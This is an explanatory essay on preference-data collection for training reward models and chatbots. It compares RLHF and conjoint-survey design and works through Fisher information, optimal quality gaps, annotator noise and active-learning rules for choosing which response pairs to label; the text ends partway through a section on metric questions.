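# Should preference queries pair responses of nearly equal quality?

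## How comparisons are used and what makes a pair hard

A preference query presents two options and asks which is better. Market researchers have put such questions to shoppers for decades. Companies that build AI chatbots now put them to paid annotators, or to other AI models acting as judges, who read two responses to the same prompt and pick one. Both groups use the answers to fit a statistical model of what people value. Collecting answers takes money and attention, so they have to choose which pairs to ask about, and one old proposal is to choose pairs that are hard to judge. Whether that is good advice depends on how the answers are used and on what "hard" means. Researchers use the word in at least four senses.

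### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

A developer can train a chess program on wins and losses, and a coding model on whether the code passes its tests. Most chatbot requests have no such check. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat this as the central difficulty because nobody can write a rule that computes how helpful or harmless a response is, so developers have to estimate the reward from human data.

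That data could consist of ideal answers written by people, and the usual pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates such answers. But good examples are expensive, and there is rarely one correct way to convey tone or politeness. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate responses than to write an ideal one.

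One reason to ask for comparisons instead of scores out of five is that people use the numbers so differently. In the aesthetic judgments that *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) analyses, one annotator's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparisons were still noisy, but they brought annotators slightly closer together. Each annotator's ranking correlated with the group's at between 0.78 and 0.92 when they compared pairs, against 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave scores.

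Liu and colleagues illustrate the comparison stage with a pair from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, and the user preferred that answer. Developers collect many thousands of such choices and use them to train a reward model. They take a language model already trained on large amounts of text and replace its final layer, which outputs words, with one that outputs a single number. They then train the network to give preferred responses higher numbers than rejected ones across the dataset.

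The chatbot then generates responses, the reward model scores them in place of the annotators, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Under strong optimisation, the chatbot can drift into text that scores well only because of mistakes in the reward model, so training includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Errors in the labels can affect the finished chatbot because they distort the scores used to train it.

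Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes a shorter route. For any given reward, the penalised training problem has an exact solution, and rearranging that solution expresses the reward in terms of the chatbot itself:

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt } x$$

Here $\pi$ is the chatbot in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. The last term cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. So DPO can train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the baseline.

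### The conjoint survey

Marketing researchers had already solved a version of this problem. Suppose a firm designing a smartwatch wants to know how much buyers value a rectangular face over a round one. *The Strategic Implications of Scale in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser, Eggers and Selove, 2019) describes the standard method. The researcher shows people whole watches that vary in face, colour, band and price, records which ones they choose, and uses those choices to estimate how much each feature contributes to a watch's utility, called its partworth. If switching from a round to a rectangular face adds more utility for some buyer than a $100 price cut does, the firm infers that this buyer would pay over $100 for it. The paper cites an estimate of 18,000 conjoint applications a year, and courts have awarded billion-dollar judgments for patent or copyright infringement based on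 such surveys.

Over 80% of these surveys use choice questions, which ask only which option is better. The rest include metric questions, which also ask how much better it is. This difference considerably changes the statistics of question design.

Reward models are closely related to conjoint surveys. Liu and colleagues show that if the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, fitting the reward model amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. A choice-based conjoint survey can use the same regression on the differences between two watches. But survey designers have more control over the features. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005) analyses a survey on laptop bags with nine features and a price, and the survey's designers knew exactly which of these each question varied. A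 reward model built on a mid-sized language model may have 4,096 features that are internal to the network and that nobody chose.

### From a quality gap to a probability

Both fields usually rely on the same model of how people choose. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) derives it from an idea in economics called random utility: a person perceives each option's true utility plus a random error, and picks whichever total is larger. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the result is the Bradley-Terry model:

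$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The difference $r_A - r_B$ is the quality gap, and a pair whose gap is close to zero is a near tie. Predictions depend only on the gap, so adding ten to every reward changes none of them.

| Quality gap | Chance of choosing the better option | Choices of the worse option, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | (neither is better) |
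| 0.2 | 55% | 45 |
| 1 | 73% | 27 |
| 2 | 88% | 12 |

Training a reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. For each pair, the training loss is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, and higher only when the model gives the rejected response the higher reward.

A gap of 1 has no meaning until we know how consistent the annotator is. One common extension multiplies the gap by a consistency parameter $\beta$ for each annotator. With a gap of 1, an annotator whose $\beta$ is 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, and one whose $\beta$ is 0.2 picks it 55% of the time. Choices alone cannot separate the size of the gap from the annotator's consistency. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let the noise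 vary by prompt and note that multiplying the rewards and the noise by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged.

Conjoint researchers call this ratio of partworths to error "scale", and it varies with the details of the survey. In the smartwatch studies, relative scale ranged from 0.35 to 1.00, depending on factors such as how realistic the pictures were and whether respondents had a stake in their answers. If respondents judge a pair of watches correctly 88% of the time in the survey with the highest scale, the formula predicts 67% for the same pair in the survey with the lowest.

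Annotators also differ. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much annotators' judgments of harm varied within a single theme. Most annotators did better than a random baseline, but the scores spread continuously, with no separate cluster of bad annotators that a developer could remove. Whether a pair is a near tie therefore depends on both the annotator and the answer format.

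### Four things that "hard" can mean

In the simplest sense, a pair is hard when the two responses are about equally good, so the person struggles to choose. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts compared long research answers from six AI systems, several of them similar in quality, and agreed with one another less than in earlier studies. Agreement rose substantially when the analysis included only three systems, one strong, one middling and one weak.

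In machine learning, "hard" more often describes a pair whose answer the learner cannot predict. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) traces the best-known use of this idea, uncertainty sampling, to 1994. This method requests labels for the cases where the model is most uncertain. For reward models, *RewardUQ* (2026) identifies limited human feedback as one source of this uncertainty. For example, a reward model trained only on comparisons about cooking and travel might have to score two answers on tax law, one of which relies on a repealed rule. Its predicted probability that the first answer is better may be near 50%, though an accountant would choose in seconds.

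Annotators also disagree on some pairs because they want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual labels from two datasets and found diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. One pair of responses addressed whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the second said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Neither response is a mistake, since some readers want the long answer and others the short one. Over 75% of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined involved matters like length, complexity or an underspecified request.

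A pair can also be hard for a model to learn, even after someone has labelled it. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded, for each of 300 test pairs, the training step from which a model reliably separated the preferred response from the rejected one. Across 40 training runs, which covered four models and varied the training data, the models learned the pairs in much the same order every time. The loss on pairs that the model had not trained on takes less compute to measure, and it gave nearly the same ranking (correlations of about 0.93).

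Gao and colleagues tested whether the late pairs were mislabelled by flipping the labels on the hardest 40%, and performance did not recover. This rules out most of those labels being backwards, but a sizeable minority could still be wrong, since flipping every label also spoils the correct ones. They also found that the useful share of the data grew with model size, from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion, so at least some of the difficulty depends on the model.

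### Hard in one sense, easy in another

These meanings overlap, which is probably why writers slide between them. They also come apart all the time.

For anyone who follows the news, the pair about the South African president has a large quality gap and is an easy choice. A reward model trained on text from 2017, when Zuma still held office, could confidently rank the pair the wrong way round. The pair would then have a high loss and count as hard to learn, but uncertainty sampling would skip it because the model's prediction is far from 50%.

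For the necklace answers, suppose for simplicity that half of the annotators see a gap of 2 in favour of the long response and half see a gap of 2 in favour of the short one. Each annotator finds the question easy and would choose the response they favour 88% of the time. The pooled labels split 50-50, so a single Bradley-Terry model fitted to them would estimate a gap of zero, even though no annotator saw the responses as nearly equal.

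Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that if each annotator answers once and anonymously, no statistical test on those answers can distinguish between three explanations of an even split. The annotators may all be answering at random, they may form two stable camps, or they may have no preference but have had to choose.

A pair can be hard to judge both because the responses are close in quality and because readers' tastes differ. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers judged writing from closely matched models. The reliability of five-reader averages was about 0.27, compared with 0.60 in an earlier study with larger differences in quality. But the readers weren't simply guessing, since one favoured the reasoning models on 70–80% of comparisons across most dimensions, while another leaned the other way.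 Taste seems to have had more influence on their judgments when the quality gap was smaller.

A slight preference can also be stable. In HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators rate how strong their preference is, Khorasani and colleagues hid one annotator's vote and looked at pairs where all the others agreed. Even when most of the others rated the better response only slightly better, the hidden vote matched theirs 96% of the time. Excluding pairs on which the remaining annotators split raises this figure, but a "slightly better" rating is still clearly different from a random choice.

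Some apparent noise also comes from a weak learner. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, many of which pair two flawed responses. None reached 0.74 on a measure of ranking accuracy where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding four simple measurements, such as response length and whether the response was a refusal, raised the best result to 0.84. Since the labels stayed the same, they can't account for all of the original difficulty.

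### Two rival claims about near ties

Advocates of near ties hold that they carry the most information per answer. As Orme, of the conjoint-software firm Sawtooth Software, put it in a line quoted by Hauser and Toubia, "a difficult choice provides better information for further refining utility estimates." Either reply shifts the estimate when the odds are even, while a reply the researcher could predict with 98% confidence changes almost nothing. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which is how much an answer should narrow the estimate of the unknown weights. Survey designers turned the idea into a rule called utility balance, which is to put options of nearly equal utility in the same question. *The importance of utility balance in efficient choice designs* (Huber and Zwerina, 1996) applied the rule to five choice designs and reduced the number of respondents needed for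 a given precision by 10–50%.

The opposing claim is that near ties mostly produce noise and tire people out. At a gap of 0.2, annotators choose the worse response in 45 of 100 labels, and nothing in the training data distinguishes those labels from good ones. Near ties may also take more effort to judge. Under a theory that Shugan published in 1980, the effort of a comparison is inversely proportional to the square of the utility difference, so halving the gap quadruples the effort. Hauser and Toubia found that response error in the laptop-bag survey was 16% larger when software picked questions by utility balance than when respondents got a fixed set. Those were metric questions, though, so the figure may not carry over to plain choices. Some researchers argue instead that people take longer over balanced options and therefore answer more carefully.

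The Bradley-Terry model already accounts for the 45 wrong labels, and near ties can still be the better queries under it, because many noisy answers to an open question provide more information than many clean answers to a largely settled one. The sceptics are right only if something goes wrong that the model leaves out. People might become less consistent as the options converge, so that $\beta$ shrinks along with the gap. Each answer might take more time or patience. The training method might fit individual labels too closely. Or the two responses might be near ties only because their text is nearly the same, in which case the answer provides little information. Liu and colleagues address this last possibility by requiring an informative comparison to have both an uncertain outcome and a large difference in features, which the two necklace answers have but two paraphrases of the same paragraph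 would not.

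## Statistical theory: which quality gap teaches most

A short calculation shows why Liu and colleagues want both an uncertain outcome and a large difference in features.

Let $w$ be the reward's unknown weights on the features and $z$ the difference in features between responses A and B. The quality gap is then $w \cdot z$, and the annotator prefers A with probability $p = \sigma(w \cdot z)$. If the annotator picks A, the estimated weights move in proportion to $(1-p)z$, and if the annotator picks B, they move in proportion to $-pz$. A surprising answer therefore moves the estimate much more than an expected one.

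Fisher information is the average square of this pull. The annotator picks A with probability $p$ and B with probability $1-p$, so the squared size averages $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2$, which simplifies to $p(1-p)$. The full expression is

$$I = p(1-p)\, z z^{\top}$$

The outer product $zz^{\top}$ is a grid of the products of every two feature differences. It shows which combinations of weights the question gives information about. For a combination written as a direction $v$ of length 1, the information is $p(1-p)(v \cdot z)^2$.

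Advocates of near ties focus on the factor $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.25 for an exact tie and falls to 0.018 at a gap of 4. The other factor grows with the square of the feature difference and is zero for identical responses. Responses that differ more also tend to be further apart in quality, so when the second factor increases, the first usually decreases.

### One feature

The conflict is greatest when the responses differ in a single feature. If that feature has weight 1, the quality gap equals $z$, so responses of equal quality are identical.

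| Quality gap | Chance of choosing the better option | $p(1-p)$ | $z^2$ | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.248 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 4 | 0.42 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 5.76 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 9 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 16 | 0.28 |

Setting the derivative of the information to zero gives $z(2p-1) = 2$, and the solution is a gap of 2.399. One question at that gap gives as much information as about 44 questions at a gap of 0.2. After 100 answers, the standard error of the weight is about 0.15 at a gap of 2.4 and about 1.0 at a gap of 0.2, so at the smaller gap a weight of 1 would be hard to distinguish from zero. Any gap between 2 and 3 gives over 90% of the maximum information.

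Toner, Grant-Muller and colleagues, in *Anything You Can Do, We Can Do Better*, derived the same number for travel surveys. They concluded that the two options should have choice probabilities of 0.917 and 0.083, and that choices near 50/50 are not efficient. The usual advice was to look for marginal choices, where the traveller is close to indifferent, and this would make sense if people never made mistakes. Suppose a traveller can pay 15 pence more to save 10 minutes. Someone who values time at 1.5 pence a minute is indifferent, and anyone who values it more should pay. Without mistakes, each answer would place the traveller's value of time above or below a known boundary, and a designer could estimate it precisely by clustering the boundaries around the likely figure. But real travellers are inconsistent, and their answers close to the boundary are nearly random.

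They also note that the formulas for ordinary regression, the natural tool for metric questions, are similar but lack the $p(1-p)$ term. The statistical case for ties therefore applies only to choice questions.

### Two features

With two features, a pair can be a tie and still differ a great deal. Suppose the features are accuracy and brevity, each with a weight of 1, and that A is two units more accurate while B is two units briefer. Then $z = (2, -2)$, the gap is zero, and the information is

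$$I = \tfrac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -4 \\ -4 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This pair's information along the direction that trades accuracy against brevity is 2, over four times the best value in the one-feature case. Doubling both differences would raise it to 8, and the pair would still be a tie. A pair with $z = (0.1, -0.1)$ is also an exact tie, but its information is only 0.005, or 1/400 of the first pair's. An annotator would be equally likely to choose either response in both pairs, but only the first pair shows much about how people trade accuracy for brevity. The advice to "ask about near ties" is therefore incomplete.

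Exact ties also provide no information about the overall size of the weights, no matter how many are collected. Multiplying the matrix above by the true weights, (1, 1), gives zero, and weights of (5, 5) or (0.1, 0.1) would also predict an even split on this pair. The same holds with any number of features, because if $w \cdot z = 0$, then every multiple of $w$ also gives zero. A pair that differs only by one unit of accuracy does distinguish these weights, since (5, 5) implies that annotators pick the better response 99% of the time and (0.1, 0.1) implies 52%.

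A developer who only wants to rank responses doesn't need the missing scale. The scale matters when training a chatbot with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. It can also matter when trading one quality off against another. Suppose the answers show that the weight on accuracy exceeds the weight on brevity by 0.05. If the weight on brevity is 1, accuracy counts for 5% more, but if it is 0.1, accuracy counts for 50% more. A set of questions therefore needs some pairs with a clear quality gap, even if its ties are well chosen.

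### Many features

Designers usually want to estimate all the weights together. A common target is D-optimality, which means maximizing the determinant of the information matrix to shrink the joint region of plausible weights. *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments* (Kanninen, 2002) derives D-optimal designs in which one attribute sets the choice probabilities. Price is a natural candidate, because the designer can vary the other attributes between their extremes in balanced combinations and then adjust the price difference until the gap has the desired size.

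For choices between two options, the best gap $c$ under this scheme satisfies $c(2p-1) = 2/K$, where $K$ is the number of unknown weights. This gap maximizes the determinant, which is proportional to $[p(1-p)]^K c^2$ when every question has the same gap. Widening the gap increases $c^2$ but shrinks $p(1-p)$, which is multiplied in once for each weight.

| Unknown weights | Best gap | Chance of choosing the better option |
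|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 92% |
| 2 | 1.54 | 82% |
| 3 | 1.22 | 77% |
| 4 | 1.04 | 74% |
| 8 | 0.72 | 67% |

This is the best statistical argument for near ties, and it gets stronger as models get larger. For a reward model with 4,096 features, the formula gives a gap of about 0.03, at which the better response wins 51% of the time. But the formula assumes the designer can set the other 4,095 features to their extremes in balanced combinations. Survey designers can do that with eight product attributes, but nobody can do it with a language model's internal features. Real response pairs chosen for a gap of 0.03 would mostly be similar in every feature.

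Toner and colleagues reach a different conclusion for several features, finding that the best gap stays at 2.4 however many there are. The two results are compatible because the studies optimise different things. Toner and colleagues optimise the precision of one weight at a time and put no limit on how far the attributes can vary. Trade-offs are then easy to learn, because a designer can always make a tie more informative by enlarging the attribute differences that offset each other. Only the overall scale remains hard to learn, which is the same as the one-feature problem. Kanninen's scheme limits the other attributes and counts every weight, so most of the effort goes into learning trade-offs.

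Making people equally likely to choose any option does not necessarily make the estimates more precise. *Designs efficiency for non-market valuation with choice modelling* (Rose and Scarpa, 2007) compares designs in which each question offered two designed options and the status quo. It scores them on balance, where 100% means that people are equally likely to choose any option, and on D-error, a measure of the combined uncertainty in the attribute weights. The design optimised for low D-error scored 10% on balance. A conventional design, which varied the attributes independently of one another, scored 16% on balance but had about 15 times the D-error.

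To give a pair any of these optimal gaps, the designer has to know the weights, which are what the survey is supposed to find out. Knowing the trade-offs between attributes isn't enough, because the gap also depends on the overall size of the weights. In an example from Rose and Scarpa, shrinking the weights to a fifth of their size leaves the willingness to pay for each attribute unchanged but lowers the chance of choosing the favourite from 95% to 57%.

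Ferrini and Scarpa (2005), in *Experimental Designs for Environmental Valuation with Choice-Experiments*, used simulations to test how much this matters. Optimised designs did well when they drew on good prior information. When such information is lacking and the researcher is unsure how people choose, Ferrini and Scarpa suggest that a conventional design may be better. In their simulations, such a design gave less biased estimates when the assumed model was wrong.

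### What error does to the best gap

The analysis so far has included only the errors that the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Additional errors can make the best quality gap larger or smaller, depending on which pairs they affect.

An annotator who is less consistent on every pair responds to each quality gap as if it were smaller. With a consistency parameter $\beta$ of 0.5, the most informative gap in the one-feature case doubles to 4.8, and the annotator still picks the better option 92% of the time at that gap.

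Random slips have a different effect. Suppose that 10% of answers get flipped regardless of the pair, because people click the wrong button or misread which response is which. The chance of recording A is then $q = 0.1 + 0.8p$, and the information becomes

$$I = \frac{0.64\,[p(1-p)]^2 z^2}{q(1-q)}$$

With label flips, the information from a comparison peaks at a gap of about 1.8, where it is 0.18, less than half of the error-free maximum. Flips remove the largest share of information at wide gaps, where it comes from the rare cases in which annotators prefer the worse response. At a gap of 4, annotators truly prefer the worse response in about 2 of 100 cases, but flips raise the recorded number to 11, so most of those recorded preferences are errors. At an exact tie, 64% of the information remains.

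Error that grows as the options converge has the opposite effect, making wider gaps more informative than narrow ones. Suppose $\beta$ equals $z/(1+z)$, so that annotators are almost fully consistent on wide gaps and careless on narrow ones. At a gap of 0.2, $\beta$ is one sixth and the information falls by a factor of 36. The best gap increases to about 3.2. This calculation treats $\beta$ as a fixed property of each pair. An analyst who knew exactly how $\beta$ depended on the gap could also learn from the pattern of errors, but the best gap would still be close to 3.

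| Quality gap | No extra error | 10% of answers flipped | Error grows near ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 1.8 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 2.4 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 3.2 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Inconsistent answers also reduce the information from ties between very different options. An annotator who is half as consistent on the accuracy-and-brevity pair provides a quarter of the information. Whether that pair is still a good question depends on how much consistency people lose when they face a real dilemma, which has to be measured.

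Toner and colleagues tested their own optimum on parking choices among staff at the University of Leeds in 1996 and found smaller gains than theory predicted. Each person compared nine pairs of parking options that varied in permit cost, time spent searching for a space and walking time. A conventional design was given to 121 people, and a design with gaps near 2.4 to another 152. In theory, the wide-gap design should have raised the t statistic for walking time (the estimate divided by its standard error) by 106%. After an adjustment for the difference in sample size, it rose by 47%. For cost, the predicted gain was 48% and the actual gain was 4%.

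The estimated weights in the wide-gap group were 30–41% as large as those in the other group, which points to more response error on questions that should have been easier. Toner and colleagues suggest that awkward, unrounded numbers may have confused people, or that some options were too extreme to take seriously. This was one survey, and the weights assumed in the design were partly wrong. But a 2008 study by Louviere and colleagues, described by Bliemer, Rose and Beelaerts van Blokland in *Experimental Design Influences on Stated Choice Outputs*, compared 44 designs and also found more error variance in the more efficient ones. So error does not always fall steadily as the gap widens. An efficient design may combine attributes in ways that people find strange at any gap.

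### If only the winner matters

All of this assumes that the goal is to estimate the weights accurately. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) instead aims for a reward model that, with high probability, picks the correct winner in every pair from a fixed pool, using as few labels as possible. For that goal, the size of a quality gap doesn't matter once its sign is clear.

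Zhao and Jun represent what is known about each pair's quality gap as a confidence interval. Methods based on D-optimality, which some researchers use to choose comparisons for language models, try to narrow these intervals. Zhao and Jun argue that it also matters whether an interval includes zero. Another label would be wasted on a pair whose interval is wide but entirely above zero, because the winner is already known, while the winner is still in doubt for a pair whose interval is narrow but includes zero.

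Their greedy rule turns this into a score. For each pair, take the interval's half-width and subtract the size of the estimated gap, ignoring its sign. The result is how far the interval would have to shrink before it excluded zero, and the next label goes to the pair with the highest score. Here is how the rule would treat three invented pairs:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Interval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
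| Tax advice | 2.0 ± 1.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Recipe | 0.1 ± 0.4 | −0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Poem | 0.6 ± 1.2 | −0.6 to 1.8 | 0.6 |

A rule based on width would choose the tax advice pair, even though its winner is already clear. Uncertainty sampling would choose the recipe pair, which has the smallest estimated gap. The greedy rule chooses the poem pair because it favors near ties, but only where the model's estimate of the gap is still imprecise.

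Zhao and Jun use a simplified example to show how many fewer labels the greedy rule can need. Each of $d$ pairs depends on its own feature, and all the gaps are 1 except the last, which is a small number $\epsilon$. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of labels, so settling a pair's winner takes roughly $1/\text{gap}^2$ labels. A width-based method spreads its labels almost evenly, because all the intervals shrink at similar rates. To settle the last pair, it has to give every pair about $1/\epsilon^2$ labels, or about $d/\epsilon^2$ in total. The greedy rule stops collecting labels for each easy pair once its winner is clear, so it needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

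Most of that saving comes from no longer querying pairs once the better response is known. If the width-based method dropped each pair once its interval excluded zero, it would also need about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$ labels in this example. The example is therefore a good argument for skipping settled pairs, but a weaker one for seeking out pairs of nearly equal quality.

The separate features also matter. No other pair shares the last feature, so the only way to find the winner of the near tie is to keep asking about it. Real responses share features, so a label on one pair can help identify the winner of another. If the weights on accuracy and brevity are 1 and 0.9, the near-duplicate pair $(0.1, -0.1)$ has a gap of 0.01, and the pair $(2, -2)$ has the same winner with a gap of 0.2. One label on the second pair provides about 400 times as much information about which feature matters more. Zhao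 and Jun's other algorithm can exploit this because it spreads labels over the whole pool to shrink each interval relative to its gap, a planning step that the greedy rule lacks.

The planning algorithm has a guarantee on how many labels it needs, which Zhao and Jun compare with the fewest that any method could need. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the main term in their bound is at most 1.2 times that minimum if no gap in the pool exceeds 2, and 7 times if the gaps reach 4. The guarantee requires repeated labeling because the confidence intervals are valid only for questions chosen without regard to earlier answers. The algorithm therefore finishes by asking all the questions from its main rounds again and fitting the final model to the new labels. The greedy rule skips this step, so its intervals are a useful guide but lack the same guarantee.

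### How the rules performed

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons. They trained only a layer of weights on top of a small frozen language model, Gemma 2, choosing pairs in batches of 50 and averaging over 50 runs. The greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five alternatives. D-optimal selection did well early and then stalled. Uncertainty sampling lagged at first and eventually came close to the greedy rule. This pattern makes sense if training first requires varied pairs to get rough estimates of the weights, and pairs of nearly equal quality help only once those estimates are good enough to identify them.

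They also used the trained models to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, with two larger reward models as judges. The greedy rule beat all five alternatives at each of three labelling budgets. Its lead over D-optimal selection was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

In the most informative experiment, which used synthetic data and the planning algorithm, Zhao and Jun built a pool of 100 response pairs described by 15 features. Sixty pairs had quality gaps between 0.61 and 1.00, and the two responses in each pair differed in a separate random direction. The other forty had gaps of about 0.045 to 0.09, so the better response would win only 51–52% of the time. Their feature differences were also small and, apart from the part that produced the gap, all lay along one shared direction.

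Uncertainty sampling concentrated its labels on the forty hard pairs. It learned a lot about the direction they shared and little about the others, so it failed to determine the winner in many of the easy pairs. In an experiment that ran to 20,000 labels, it did much worse than every other method, including random selection. The planning algorithm did best. The result shows that always querying the closest pair can fail badly, even when annotators behave exactly as the model assumes and the only goal is to pick winners. It doesn't show how often real data looks like this, because Zhao and Jun designed the pool.

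### Where the assumptions give way

The theory assumes that the features are fixed. This held in Zhao and Jun's tests because they froze the language model to isolate the effect of pair selection from other changes in the network. Developers more often train the whole network, so the features change as labels arrive. A pair can then look nearly tied because the model has not yet learned the feature that separates the two responses. Labelling that pair could be very useful, but not because of its true quality gap, and the confidence intervals would not account for the missing feature.

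The theory also assumes that each repeated query gets a new, independent label from a single Bradley-Terry model with no exact ties. A dataset such as HH-RLHF has one fixed label per pair, so repeating a query returns the same label. With live annotators, the two necklace answers from the previous section would have a pooled gap of zero, so the interval would keep including zero however many people compared them, and the greedy rule would keep choosing that pair.

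Random labelling errors do less harm than a bias that annotators share. If 10% of answers are flipped at random, settling a near tie takes about 56% more labels, but the estimate still converges on the right winner. Suppose instead that annotators treat the longer response as 0.2 better than it is. If the shorter response is better by 0.1, most labels will favour the longer one, and more labels will only make the model more confident in the wrong winner. If the shorter response is better by 2.4, the same bias reduces the apparent gap to 2.2 and leaves the winner unchanged. Small systematic errors can therefore reverse the winner in near ties, which are also the pairs the greedy rule tends to select.

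The goal is open to question because it counts every wrong winner equally. In the stylised example with 100 pairs, the greedy rule gives half of its 200 labels to one pair with a gap of 0.1. If the gap were 0.01, that pair would need about 10,000 labels to identify the better response, which annotators would choose only 50.2% of the time. Zhao and Jun defend the goal on the grounds that a reward model should do more than find the single best response. If it correctly ranks the best of three responses but confuses the other two, a measure based only on the top choice will miss the mistake. That is a fair objection to such measures, but it doesn't show that a mistake over a trivial difference matters as much as one over a large difference.

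Another way to count mistakes is to weight each wrong winner by the size of the quality gap. If the model treats each pair separately and takes its single label as correct, the expected loss is the gap times the chance that the label is wrong. This loss peaks at a gap of about 1.3. With 25 labels per pair, the peak moves to about 0.3, where the model still picks the wrong winner 23% of the time. At a gap of 0.05 it is wrong 45% of the time, but the expected loss is only a third as large because the gap is so small. By this measure, closer pairs become more useful to label as labels per pair increase, though exact ties are never useful. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the chatbot trained on it, so theory alone doesn't establish which way of counting mistakes is closer to what a developer needs.

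## Survey experiments: does matching options in utility improve estimates

Utility balance entered market research through adaptive conjoint analysis (ACA), a program sold by Sawtooth Software. ACA first asks respondents to rate the features of a product. It converts the ratings into rough partworths and builds pairs of products whose estimated utilities are as close as possible. The respondent says which product is better and by how much, and the program uses the answer to revise the partworths before it builds the next pair. Hauser and Toubia report that ACA accounted for 37% of Sawtooth's sales in 2001, and that its rule for picking questions had not changed since programmers wrote it for the Apple II in the late 1970s.

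The motive for matching options was sensible. If one laptop is faster, lighter and cheaper than the other, the researcher learns almost nothing from the answer and the respondent gets bored. But ACA uses metric questions, and the statistical case for near ties applies only to choice questions. Researchers later worked out that case for surveys, and it led to a different kind of design.

### Balance as a way to save respondents

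Designers of choice surveys traditionally assumed that every partworth was zero. This makes every question a tie and $p(1-p)$ the same everywhere, so the designer only has to vary the attributes independently. If people do care about the attributes, some of the resulting questions have an obvious winner, and their answers provide little information.

Huber and Zwerina started from rough prior estimates of the partworths and repaired such designs by swapping and relabelling. A swap exchanges the two options' levels of an attribute in a single question. If watch A has the better face, the better band and the lower price, exchanging the two prices creates a trade-off. Relabelling applies to the whole survey. A design is a grid of codes, such as price level 1, 2 or 3, and the designer can exchange the meanings of codes 1 and 3 throughout. This leaves the attributes as independent as before but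 changes which levels appear together in a question. A computer can try many such changes and keep those that reduce the overall uncertainty in the partworths. In one of the designs, as Hauser and Toubia describe it, the number of balanced pairs rose from none to 11 of 15, and efficiency rose by 33%.

The 10–50% saving in respondents depends on how accurate the prior estimates are. When Huber and Zwerina made those estimates badly wrong, the gains shrank but were still substantial. In the Sawtooth Software conference proceedings (2000), Keith Chrzan and Bryan Orme show why priors matter, using computers with three levels each of processor speed and memory. They banned two combinations, the slowest processor with the least memory and the fastest with the most. If buyers value the levels at −1, 0 and 1, the ban removes the best and worst products and raises efficiency by 22%, but if buyers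 don't care about either attribute, it lowers efficiency by 13%.

All these figures are calculated from the information matrix and assume that people answer a balanced question as consistently as a lopsided one. For near ties, information falls with the square of consistency, so a 5% rise in response error would cancel a saving of about 10% in respondents, and a 41% rise would cancel a saving of about 50%. The 16% rise that Hauser and Toubia found in the laptop-bag survey would cancel a saving of about 26%, if it carried over from metric questions to choices.

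### Why metric questions don't reward balance

In a metric question, the respondent reports the quality gap with some error. If the error is equally large on every question, an answer of "30 points better" measures its gap as precisely as an answer of "2 points better". Each question then adds $zz^{\top}$ to the information matrix, whatever the gap, so pairing options of nearly equal quality brings no benefit.

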